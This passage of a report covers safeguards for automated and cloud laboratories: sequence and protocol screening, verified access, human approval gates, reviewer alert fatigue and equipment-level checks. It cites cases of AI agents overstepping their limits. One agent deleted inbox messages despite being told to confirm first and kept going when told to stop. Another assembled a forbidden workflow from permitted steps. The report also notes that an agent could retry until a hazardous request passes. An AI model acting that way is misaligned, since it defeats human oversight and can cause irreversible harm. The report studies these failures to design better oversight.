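| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU funding and procurement | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening across the EU | €4.6 billion |

The mandatory option avoids about €6 in losses for each €1 spent. Benefits grow faster than coverage in this model, partly because fewer suppliers remain that don't check. The ranking of the three policies is more credible than the exact amounts, which depend on estimates of the probability and cost of rare disasters that nobody can measure well. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the study.

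AutoDNA can synthesise its own DNA, so it can make sequences that no supplier has checked. A laboratory with that ability takes on the supplier's responsibilities, so it should screen the sequence and the requester before synthesis starts. The agent that designs the sequence shouldn't also approve it.

### Cloud laboratories

In a cloud laboratory, such as Ginkgo's, customers send instructions over the internet and automated equipment runs their experiments. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, describes these laboratories as an emerging business model that is hard to fit into export controls. Export controls mostly deal with goods and technology that cross a border, but a cloud laboratory's customer may be in another country and receive only data.

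*Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors* (Lee, Persaud and colleagues, RAND, April 2025) surveys 15 cloud laboratory organisations around the world. It lists each one's size, number of instruments, location and scientific field, and discusses how customers could misuse such facilities to develop chemical or biological weapons. The inventory is a useful overview of the industry, but a laboratory's size and equipment don't show how carefully it reviews requests.

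People who follow the field disagree about how serious a biological risk cloud laboratories pose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, expects agents and cloud laboratories together to reduce the expertise that advanced biology requires. The online forum post *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* is more sceptical. Its author accepts that customers could use a cloud laboratory to produce data for making pathogens more dangerous, but doesn't count this among the most worrying biological risks. The author still wants operators to begin adding safeguards, because automation will improve.

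The safeguards in that post resemble those for DNA orders. Operators would screen each request for hazardous features and check that the customer is legitimate, and standards, legislation and industry groups would make sure they did. The inclusion of industry groups suggests that much still depends on each operator's own choices.

Recent research gives an operator little reason to expect that somebody else, such as the developer of the software that designed the protein, has already stopped a harmful project. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (July 2026), Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues investigated whether developers could build barriers into biological design tools to stop AI agents from helping non-experts misuse them. They found the barriers ineffective against today's agents. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned that restricting individual tools or datasets may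 achieve less as agents learn to combine many of them.

These findings are about software and don't show that physical safeguards fail in the same way. A cloud laboratory controls its reagents, its rooms and the start of each run. It should make its own checks at these points, even when an earlier tool has labeled the design safe.

### Screening whole protocols

DNA screening doesn't apply to experiments that use no synthetic DNA, such as growing a microbe from a sample under changing conditions. Somebody has to read the protocols for those experiments. Two small projects, both prototypes, have tried to automate the first reading.

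*OmnyraCloud*, Mathew's project with the AI safety group Apart Research, screens whole protocols instead of only the sequences in them, because a series of individually harmless steps can serve a dangerous goal. It accepts protocols in formats that laboratory robots already use. A language model analyses each protocol in five stages and rates several kinds of risk.

A hackathon project by Gault screens protocols with ten fixed checks. They cover the apparent aim of the complete protocol, where the materials came from, what happens to the waste and whether the facility suits the work. The program returns a threat level, a confidence rating, a list of suspicious steps and a list of missing information, then queues the protocol for human review. Gault describes the goal as early triage, not a final decision.

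The list of missing information may be the most practical part. In the swine fever example, the robot's code didn't show whether the samples contained live virus, which was the important fact. A program that only rated the code would have to guess. If it also identifies what is missing, it can send the user a question, which takes little effort and is often enough to clear an honest request.

The two designs have the same weaknesses as their counterparts in chemistry. Fixed checks cover only the patterns that somebody thought to include, and a language model's answers may vary. A laboratory could run both and let either one send a protocol to a person.

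Neither project is good evidence of how such a screen would perform in daily use. Gault's program comes with eight example protocols. Even if a screen classified all eight correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 31%. Developers also tend to choose examples with the problems their checks were written to find, while real customers submit incomplete protocols for unusual but harmless purposes. Turner wants evaluations of the complete system, where agents can act as well as write text, to measure whether the screen detects and correctly classifies risky experiments before they run.

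False alarms would be a serious problem even for a much better screen, because harmful requests are presumably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a screen flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. It would flag 9 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. If the laboratory refused every flagged request, it would turn away more than a hundred legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped.

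A flag should therefore start a review, unless the request is plainly for a weapon. The reviewer can ask what the work is for, contact the institution or consult a biosafety officer, which will resolve most cases. The laboratory also needs to monitor how carefully reviewers read flagged requests, since most flags will be false.

### Verified access

Reviews would go faster if the laboratory already knew its users. Tiered access opens some tools, data or services only to people who have proved who they are and where they work, and requires the strongest proof for the most sensitive resources.

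Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of checks, modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. They argue that filters on biological AI models are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Checking whether a person works at a university is easier than checking whether an unfamiliar protein is toxic.

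Others would set access tiers by the risk of the tool or dataset. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, in which access to each biological AI tool depends on its risk level. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Guerra recommends a similar arrangement for the datasets most open to misuse. Guerra also wants large public projects to produce more of the data that medicine needs.

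An automated laboratory could apply the same idea to physical work. A new user might have access only to common harmless organisms and reagents, while a researcher whose institution has confirmed both the project and its biosafety approval could request others. Most users never need anything dangerous, so they would avoid a long check. The laboratory would also have a record of who requested what, which Turner considers a necessary safeguard.

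Such a record puts customers' privacy at risk. To judge whether a request fits a customer's work, the laboratory has to know what that work is, and a company may not want a contractor to hold its unpublished plans alongside the names of its scientists. The file would also be valuable to a thief. The laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping only what a later investigation would need and restricting who can read it, but it still needs some information about people to verify them.

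Verification can also exclude legitimate researchers. Somebody at a new start-up, in a community laboratory or at an institution the operator does not know may lack the employer, official e-mail address and biosafety committee that a university biologist has. Scientists in the countries where Zakaria and colleagues found little screening infrastructure may also find it hardest to satisfy a foreign operator. Zakaria and colleagues favour treating screening as a matter of degree, so that providers can adopt it in steps, and the same approach could work for users. For example, an independent researcher could begin with low-risk experiments and obtain a reference from a recognised laboratory before moving on to riskier ones.

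Axios reports the wider objection that restricting public access could slow science. Biology has benefited from open data, and having to apply for access discourages some people. The size of the slowdown depends on where the operator sets the boundaries between tiers. A researcher measuring the yield of a harmless protein will hardly notice the system if nearly all experiments stay in the lowest tier. But if the operator puts everything unfamiliar in the top tier, the system will delay the novel work that automated laboratories are supposed to speed up.

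Feldman and colleagues argue for checking people mainly because it is hard to predict what a protein will do, but this is also a problem for verified access. Sequence screening works largely by resemblance, so it can flag a harmless gene that closely matches a dangerous one and miss a dangerous protein that is unlike any known one. Verifying the customer makes malice less likely but doesn't show what the protein does, so an honest, verified scientist can still make something hazardous by accident.

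Sequences and protocols from verified users still need to be checked. If a sequence has no match in the screening database, its danger is unknown, as it is for a chemical missing from a hazard database. For an unfamiliar protein, a biosafety officer might allow a small amount to be made in a cell-free reaction before anyone puts the gene into a living organism that could multiply. The results would give the officer a better basis for the next decision than the sequence or the user's credentials.

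## Human approval and the limits of the agent's authority

A hazard screen helps only if somebody acts on its warnings, so a laboratory has to decide who will do that and how much of the agent's work they must approve. An approval gate is a point where work stops until an authorised person permits it. A laboratory can put a gate before each step, protocol or campaign, or let the agent work until something unusual happens.

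### Steps, protocols, campaigns and exceptions

Agents can already act at several of these levels. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that submits single tasks, protocols or whole optimisation campaigns when a scientist asks in ordinary language. The number of approvals differs greatly between levels.

| What a person approves | Approvals needed | Best suited to | Main weakness |
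|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 11,382 for AutoDNA's storage job | A few hazardous actions | One step rarely reveals the purpose, and the reviewer tires |
| Each protocol | More than 580 for Ginkgo's project, if each plate counts as one | New materials or procedures | The equipment waits for a person, including overnight |
| Each campaign | One | A range of conditions that somebody has assessed | A mistake in the limits affects every experiment |
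| Exceptions only | One per alarm | Routine work with well-understood materials | The software has to recognise the exception |

Requiring human approval for individual steps is practical only for a short list of actions. In *PUDA*, Ren, Tan and colleagues (2026) suggest that an agent could wait for approval before it moves instruments, applies voltage, heats a reactor or uses up samples. Almost every protocol involves moving an instrument or using up a sample, so a laboratory that required approval for all four actions would have to review almost every protocol.

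A-Lab is at the other end of the range. *LAP* (2026) describes it as making materials around the clock with "no human in the loop". However, its robots call a student when a rack jams, and people restricted its targets beforehand.

### Routing proposals by risk

A laboratory can use all four levels at once, choosing the level for each proposal according to its risk. Some consumer agents already work this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declines some high-risk tasks.

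Suppose a chemist has approved a campaign that varies the temperature of one reaction between 20 and 60 °C, using 0.2-millilitre wells and five listed solvents. The laboratory's software might route the agent's proposals like this.

| Proposal | Reason | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A listed solvent at 55 °C | Inside the assessed range | Runs under the campaign approval |
| A listed solvent at 70 °C | Outside the range, but with known hazards | A chemist approves the protocol |
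| A sixth solvent | Nobody has assessed it with these reagents | Hazard screen, then a chemist approves the protocol |
| The best mixture in a one-litre flask | Slower heat loss and a bigger spill | The safety officer approves the protocol, and someone on site approves the heating step |
| A prohibited toxic product | No change would make it acceptable | Refusal |

The tier should reflect how likely, how severe and how reversible the worst plausible result is. A separate program should assign the tier based on the materials, amounts and conditions, because an agent aiming for a high yield may describe a hot reaction as routine. Work that requires review by an institutional committee still goes to that committee, whatever tier the program assigns.

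No set of tiers covers everything an agent might propose, so the laboratory also needs a default. Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of LabOS, told GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, that instructions to a laboratory agent should include the line "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Under this rule, a person reviews the actions nobody thought to forbid, which an agent working from a list of forbidden actions would be free to take. Cong would also have people judge the risks of certain actions, such as editing a human gene.

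Written instructions may not be enough to keep an agent within its limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In a laboratory, the software that passes commands to the equipment should hold the list of approved actions and reject anything else.

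Cong's rule can also be too strict if people apply it literally. Coscientist corrected a wrong command name for its heater-shaker without asking anyone, and few chemists would want to be woken to approve such a small fix. The protocol can list permitted repairs, such as repeating a failed measurement twice, and leave all other repairs to a person.

### The Toronto campaign

Liu and colleagues tested campaign approval on a real instrument at the University of Toronto. They wanted to find which of six oxidant systems, and what amount of it, would produce the most of a particular organic dye. People pipetted the reactions into 28 wells by hand, left them for 16 hours and stopped them chemically. The agent had authority to use the equipment only for measurements. It could choose which wells to analyze with an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass, and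 then interpret the results.

The agent drafted the campaign's limits from the researcher's requirements, and the software showed them on a card with buttons to approve or deny. The approval covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the permitted wells. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could act, and could turn it off at any time to suspend the agent without rewriting the limits.

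After that, the agent needed no further sign-off. Software checked each request against the approved limits and the instrument's state before anything ran. The agent couldn't approve its own campaign, run an unregistered sample, exceed the budget, delete records or edit the history of its actions.

During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room. The software refused or deferred 12 of them, or 2.6%.

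| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for it |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Endless resubmission |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
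| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

Only the first refusal stopped the agent from acting before it had authority. The agent responded well by posting its request in the project room for the researcher to review. The two refusals over an existing campaign also protected the approval, because a second set of limits could have conflicted with the first. The other nine were useful because they kept the queue in order and avoided wasting the budget, but they are not very informative about danger.

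The agent never requested an unapproved method or an experiment after its budget was exhausted, so no request was refused for either reason. This is reassuring about the agent, but it means the campaign did not test those two checks against a real violation.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, while the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Three organic chemists agreed with its identification of the dye, and conventional software confirmed which oxidant was best.

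The agent had instructions to treat a refusal as information for correcting its next attempt. This is sensible when the refusal means the instrument is busy. If a laboratory adds hazard checks to such a system, it should give the agent a different instruction for refusals from those checks, because the agent could otherwise keep making small corrections until a dangerous request passed.

### What the approval did not cover

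About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, although the researcher later asked for two more. The researcher was entitled to want more measurements, and these posed no obvious danger. But if the record had held a temperature limit, someone could have raised it the same way without anyone reviewing the hazard.

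Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so its performance on the real equipment is unknown. It is designed to block new submissions and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases it, but it lets an injection already in progress finish. That is fine for a measurement lasting a few minutes but would be inadequate for an overheating reaction. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a campaign that pauses for human review when a predefined bad condition occurs.

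They describe their checks as operational, not chemical, so any judgement about hazards had to come from the chemists who reviewed the agent's design. An agent that could start new reactions would need such a judgement for every mixture it might choose.

### How the budget changed the search

Since the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign couldn't show how the agent would choose with fewer injections. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets of 1 to 28 injections. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, received the recorded measurement for each well it selected.

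With a budget of one or two injections, the agent never found the best well. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 on average. But when the budget was 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at its 21st injection.

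The 28-injection result comes from a single run, so it needs repeating. If repeat runs confirm it, the person who approves a budget also influences how the agent searches. A generous budget may do little harm when each measurement is safe, but in a campaign that makes new mixtures it could lead the agent to run many experiments it would have skipped under a tighter limit, each of which uses reagents, produces waste and carries some risk. The approver should therefore state whether the goal is to find one good result quickly or to map the whole range.

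### How many alerts reach the reviewer

If a person had approved each of the roughly 36,000 mixtures in Ginkgo's six-month project, that person would have made about 200 decisions a day. A campaign of that size needs software to choose which proposals people see.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 in 10,000 proposals is dangerous, and that a screen flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 36,000 proposals, an average of 3.6 would be dangerous, and the screen would flag about 3.4 of those. It would also flag about 360 harmless proposals, so the reviewer would receive about 363 alerts, of which roughly one in 106 would be for a dangerous proposal.

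Spread over six months, this averages only two alerts a day. The harder problem is that a real alert arrives about once every seven or eight weeks. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time and would rarely see a sign that something was wrong.

Reducing false alarms may therefore help more than catching a few more hazards. If the screen wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless proposals instead of 1%, the reviewer would receive about 39 alerts, and one in 12 would involve a dangerous proposal. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would catch only about 0.14 more dangerous proposals.

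### Would people review the alerts well?

No published study measures how well chemists or biologists review a laboratory agent's proposals over months. The closest evidence comes from software and hospitals, and most of it is discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people supervise its coding agent. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

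If laboratory reviewers did no better, they would let about three of the 3.4 dangerous proposals run. They would probably do better, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake, while a chemist may have to stand next to the reactor. Anthropic was also introducing an automated replacement for manual review, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review badly.

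According to the company's usage figures, users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single step. This favours asking them to approve protocols and campaigns rather than individual steps.

Tired reviewers may also switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Even after a hundred approvals in a row, a laboratory shouldn't conclude that the chemist would be happy for the agent to stop asking.

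Hospital staff are a closer comparison, since they are trained professionals and a missed alert can injure someone. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Staff may have too much work and too many alerts to sort through, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

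A British study summarised in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it can't establish the cause. Of the 48 studies in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore or disable the alarms. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared while they were busy with something else.

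A laboratory reviewer who gets two alerts a day is unlikely to have too many to read. The bigger risk is that the reviewer stops reading them carefully because they are familiar, particularly if the screen keeps flagging the same harmless pair of solvents. A chemist should assess that pair once and add it to the permitted list, with limits on quantity and temperature, so that it no longer triggers alerts within those limits.

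Reviewers can also fail because they trust the software's advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

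Expertise helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right when given bad advice. A screen that labels a protocol "probably safe" could have the same effect on a chemist. The chemist should therefore read the protocol and record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.

### A person in every loop, or people who set the limits

The case for having a person review every round of experiments is strongest where experiments fail in ways that software doesn't detect. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups, slow drift and ambiguous instructions among the problems that can ruin a sound biological plan. A scientist who looks at each round of results may spot one of these before the next round builds on it. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess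 automation*, expect combining AI decisions with sustained human oversight to be the most practical approach to bioprocessing in the near term, citing the field's biological complexity and its regulatory and safety requirements.

People also remain responsible for what the laboratory does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers can't test every sequence of actions beforehand, because agents are built to work without step-by-step instructions. Somebody therefore has to be able to intervene while the agent is running.

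But the same paper gives the best reason to doubt that constant approval works. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As the machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is least prepared for the rare case that needs them. A chemist who approves an agent's reactions for two years without running any may become worse at recognising a bad one.

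Alternatively, people can set the goals and limits and leave routine choices to the agent. Cong compares this to a passenger choosing the destination of a self-driving car, and cites a 68% lower crash rate per mile for such cars than for human drivers. The comparison is weaker for laboratories because they have no similar record of accidents per experiment. Cong doesn't want fully self-driving laboratories, and would have scientists set the objectives, interpret the results and govern the risks.

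The Toronto campaign supports the case for limits, at least for measurements. Software could make all 12 refusals by applying written rules, and a person approving each injection would have had to stay up overnight or leave the instrument idle. But the campaign is little guide to new reactions, where the limits have to cover hazards that may never have been measured.

Setting limits in advance doesn't help if the limits only postpone the decision. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second answered only the questions that an automated reviewer sent them, and a third wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

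The group with rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that had to approve every action and 54% for the group with automated review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but people wrote only 16 of them.

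The participants in Yan's study were running errands, and a safety officer would presumably write firmer rules. Even so, if a laboratory's rule for every hard case is "ask the chemist", the chemist still has to decide each one. The Toronto limits avoided this problem because a well was either on the list or not, so nobody received a message asking whether to allow one more injection.

The choice between the two approaches depends mostly on whether somebody can assess the whole range beforehand. If they can, campaign approval is better, because one careful review is worth more than hundreds of hurried ones. If they can't, as with a new compound, a person should approve each protocol until there are enough results to define a range. In both cases, a scientist should read the results regularly, since learning from them is more engaging than clicking "approve".

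Published rankings of agents may encourage laboratories to remove approval gates too early. Li and colleagues rank chemistry agents by the largest feedback loop each can close without mandatory human intervention, so adding an approval gate can make an agent look less advanced.

### What a reviewer must see

A permitted action can be dangerous because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only the last step looks fine. The laboratory equivalent is rinsing a tube with solvent while it still holds oxidiser.

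Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about office tasks. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
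| The original limits and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final rearrangement also seemed to help, but after statistical adjustment the difference could still be zero. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where each of the fuller screens led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

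Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. At that rate, laboratory reviewers would stop about 2.6 of the 3.4 dangerous proposals in the example. That is far better than half of one, but the equipment's own protections would still have to stop the remaining 0.8 or so.

Applied to a laboratory, these results suggest that the approval screen should contain:

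- the approved limits, in their original words;
- the exact protocol that will run, with its materials, amounts, temperatures and equipment, taken from the control software and not from the agent's summary;
- the combined effect of the protocol and earlier work, including what remains in vessels and waste bottles;
- the evidence for each hazard estimate, with missing data marked as missing.

The reviewer should also see whether anyone can stop or reverse the action once it starts. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing this in permission prompts for software, where a backup can often restore a deleted file. The information matters more in a laboratory, because a chemist can't unmix two reagents.

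When the agent proposes a whole plate, the screen can highlight how it differs from the last plate a person approved. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this batch review because people judge related actions better when they see them together. For Ginkgo's plates, the reviewer might see two new reagents and one higher concentration instead of 384 wells.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Even with a good screen, reviewers don't stay alert for six months. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks and having experts regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them.

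Planted errors would be especially useful in a laboratory because real ones are rare. If only three or four alerts in a campaign deserve rejection, nobody can tell a careful reviewer from a lucky one. Adding 20 fictitious dangerous proposals would let the laboratory estimate how many the reviewer catches, and would raise the share of alerts that deserve rejection from about 1% to 6%. The control software would have to block these proposals permanently so that a mistaken approval could never start a robot. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews.

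They also recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from the approval. In the Toronto campaign, the researcher who wanted the measurements approved the limits and then raised them. That is acceptable for harmless injections, but a second person should approve a hazardous reaction, ideally someone who doesn't need the result for a paper. A second reviewer also provides some protection against misuse.

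### Records and the right to change or withdraw approval

An approval should apply only to the version the person read. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details on the screen, and their system checks again if those details change. A laboratory can do the same by storing the approved protocol with the approver's name and the time, then comparing it with the protocol that reaches the robots. If the agent changes a solvent after approval, the two protocols won't match and the changed one goes back to the reviewer.

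The Toronto system keeps the agent's tool calls, their results and the final summaries, and attributes changes to both the researcher's account and the agent. Liu and colleagues still list as future work a single log that combines sample preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and human interventions. Without one, an investigator would have to reconstruct an accident from several sources. A log is also more trustworthy if nobody can alter it unnoticed. Ren and colleagues' software calculates a code from the project's records, and the code changes if anyone edits them.

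Researchers will often have good reasons to change a limit halfway through a campaign, as the Toronto researcher did. The software should make that easy, because otherwise people will find another way to do it. The form could show the old and new values, ask for a reason and send the change to the same hazard screen and approver as the original. A change that narrows the limits, such as a lower maximum temperature, could take effect while it waits for review, provided the software confirms that it is safe for the reaction in progress.

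A reviewer may also want to correct a proposal instead of accepting or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who changes the settings or adds information before the action runs. In a laboratory, the corrected protocol would then go back through the hazard screen.

Withdrawing approval should be simpler than giving it. Anyone who works near the equipment should be able to pause a campaign, including a technician with no authority to start one, but only an authorised person should be able to resume it. In the Toronto system, turning off the execution switch takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. The campaign's approval also has to state what happens to a reaction in progress after a pause, such as which stirrers and cooling pumps keep running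 and who goes to check on it.

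## Checks between an approved plan and the equipment

A protocol that was safe when a chemist approved it can be unsafe by the time the robots run it, and the approval form would not show the difference. If the chemist approved heating a mixture to 60 °C, the software might send 140, the Fahrenheit equivalent, to a heater that uses Celsius. The inventory might list a cooling bath as full after somebody has drained it. A technician might have moved a vessel, so that the robot adds a reagent to the wrong one. The temperature probe might have drifted until it reads five degrees low.

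*Safe-SDL*, a safety framework from February 2026, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a correctly written command and a safe one. To catch unsafe commands, a laboratory can use software to check each command's format, whether the agent is allowed to use it, and the state of the materials and equipment. The software then simulates the protocol in a digital twin and monitors the real run. Interlocks and an emergency stop are backups in case the software is wrong.

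### From protocol to command

A format check compares each command with a description of what the device accepts. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a heater, with the unit set to degrees Celsius and a range of 4 to 150 °C. Software using that description would reject a request for 300 °C but accept the mistaken 140 °C, because that temperature is safe for the heater even if it isn't for the mixture. To catch that error, the software also has to compare the command with the approved 60 °C. Ginkgo's format check had a similar weakness when it passed a plate containing only two sugars.

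Some errors arise earlier, when a language model turns a chemist's request into steps. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could catch its own mistakes while writing protocols for a liquid-handling robot. In guided self-checks, the agent checked specific points, such as whether solid amounts were in milligrams and whether each heating step allowed enough time. In unguided checks, a reasoning model reviewed the whole procedure until it found no more errors or had done five reviews. The team ran 20 versions of the agent ten times on each of five written experiments, then compared the results with procedures prepared by hand.

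Unguided checks corrected chemical amounts better than guided checks did, cutting the error by 37% in the simplest type of agent and by more than half in the others. Guided checks were better at correcting the steps. Some of the gain from unguided checks probably came from using a reasoning model as the reviewer, even when the rest of the agent didn't use one. The models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old now.

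One of the errors shows why a format check isn't enough. The agent should have queried its calculation tool for the concentration of "28% ammonia", but it entered "ammonia" and got the wrong figure. Both are valid chemical names. An expert who worked with the agent missed other errors, including omitted stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. Without stirring, a heated reaction can develop hot spots. AutoLabs uses conventional code to write the final robot file, which avoids formatting errors, but any step missing from the procedure will also be missing from the file.

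PUDA, a system by Ren and colleagues, lets an agent send an instrument only the commands that the instrument's reviewed driver makes public. Engineers write a driver for each instrument, a program that turns a command such as "dispense" into the instrument's own instructions. PUDA checks that each command exists, has the required inputs and uses values of the right type and range. The agent can't rewrite a driver during an experiment. A coding agent may help to improve one between experiments, but the new version needs review and testing before anyone uses it.

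A permitted command can still be wrong at a particular moment. For example, adding 10 millilitres is fine when a flask is empty but not when it is full. The elmerdata.ai blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns that a command labelled "read" may use up part of a sample, so engineers should classify commands by their physical effects.

### The state of the laboratory

The software needs a current record of the laboratory to check whether the flask is full. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes VERID, a Google system that records the position, contents and liquid height of every well, along with the plates and pipette tips on the robot's deck. The record persists between runs. In one test, communication failed while an agent was diluting the last of four dyes, and the agent continued from that point without repeating the other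 three.

Resuming is riskier if the connection fails while a pump is dispensing. The software may have no record of how much liquid came out, and repeating the command could double the dose. Zhang and colleagues propose giving each command a unique key, so that the software doesn't run the same request twice, and distinguishing commands that a device has accepted from those it has completed. The lab would still need a balance or a level sensor to measure a partial addition.

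*Safe-SDL* puts the checks in a fixed sequence modelled on database transactions. The software records the request, locks the equipment, simulates the change, tests the simulated result against the limits, makes the change and confirms the outcome. The lock stops another program from changing the equipment between the check and the run. It doesn't stop a person from moving a plate, so the software also needs cameras or position sensors.

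Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried this kind of check on instruments connected through Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, an interface that lets agents operate equipment. They set up six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop. According to elmerdata.ai, the system blocked all six before any device moved. Six trials are too few to rule out that the system misses as many as 39% of such faults.

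### Rehearsal in a digital twin

Before running a protocol, VERID copies its record of the laboratory and simulates the protocol on the copy, fast-forwarding through the waiting periods. If the simulation succeeds, VERID checks the protocol again against the live record just before the robots start. In one simulation, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips.

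The new plan passed the rehearsal but caused an error that the simulator didn't model. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside seven of the eight tips, and the film washed into the wells, adding about 41% to the intended 12 microlitres. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, delivered the right amount but looked faulty because its result differed from the others. The agent found the cause by repeating the test and leaving a different tip dry.

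Another unmodelled error spoiled a dilution series in which each of 11 steps should have halved the concentration. The robot pipetted from the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so it carried too much dye forward. For most of the dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. At 1.45-fold per step, 11 steps would dilute the dye about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold. If the liquid had been a potent drug, the last well would have held about 34 times the recorded concentration. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person worked out the physical cause from side-view video.

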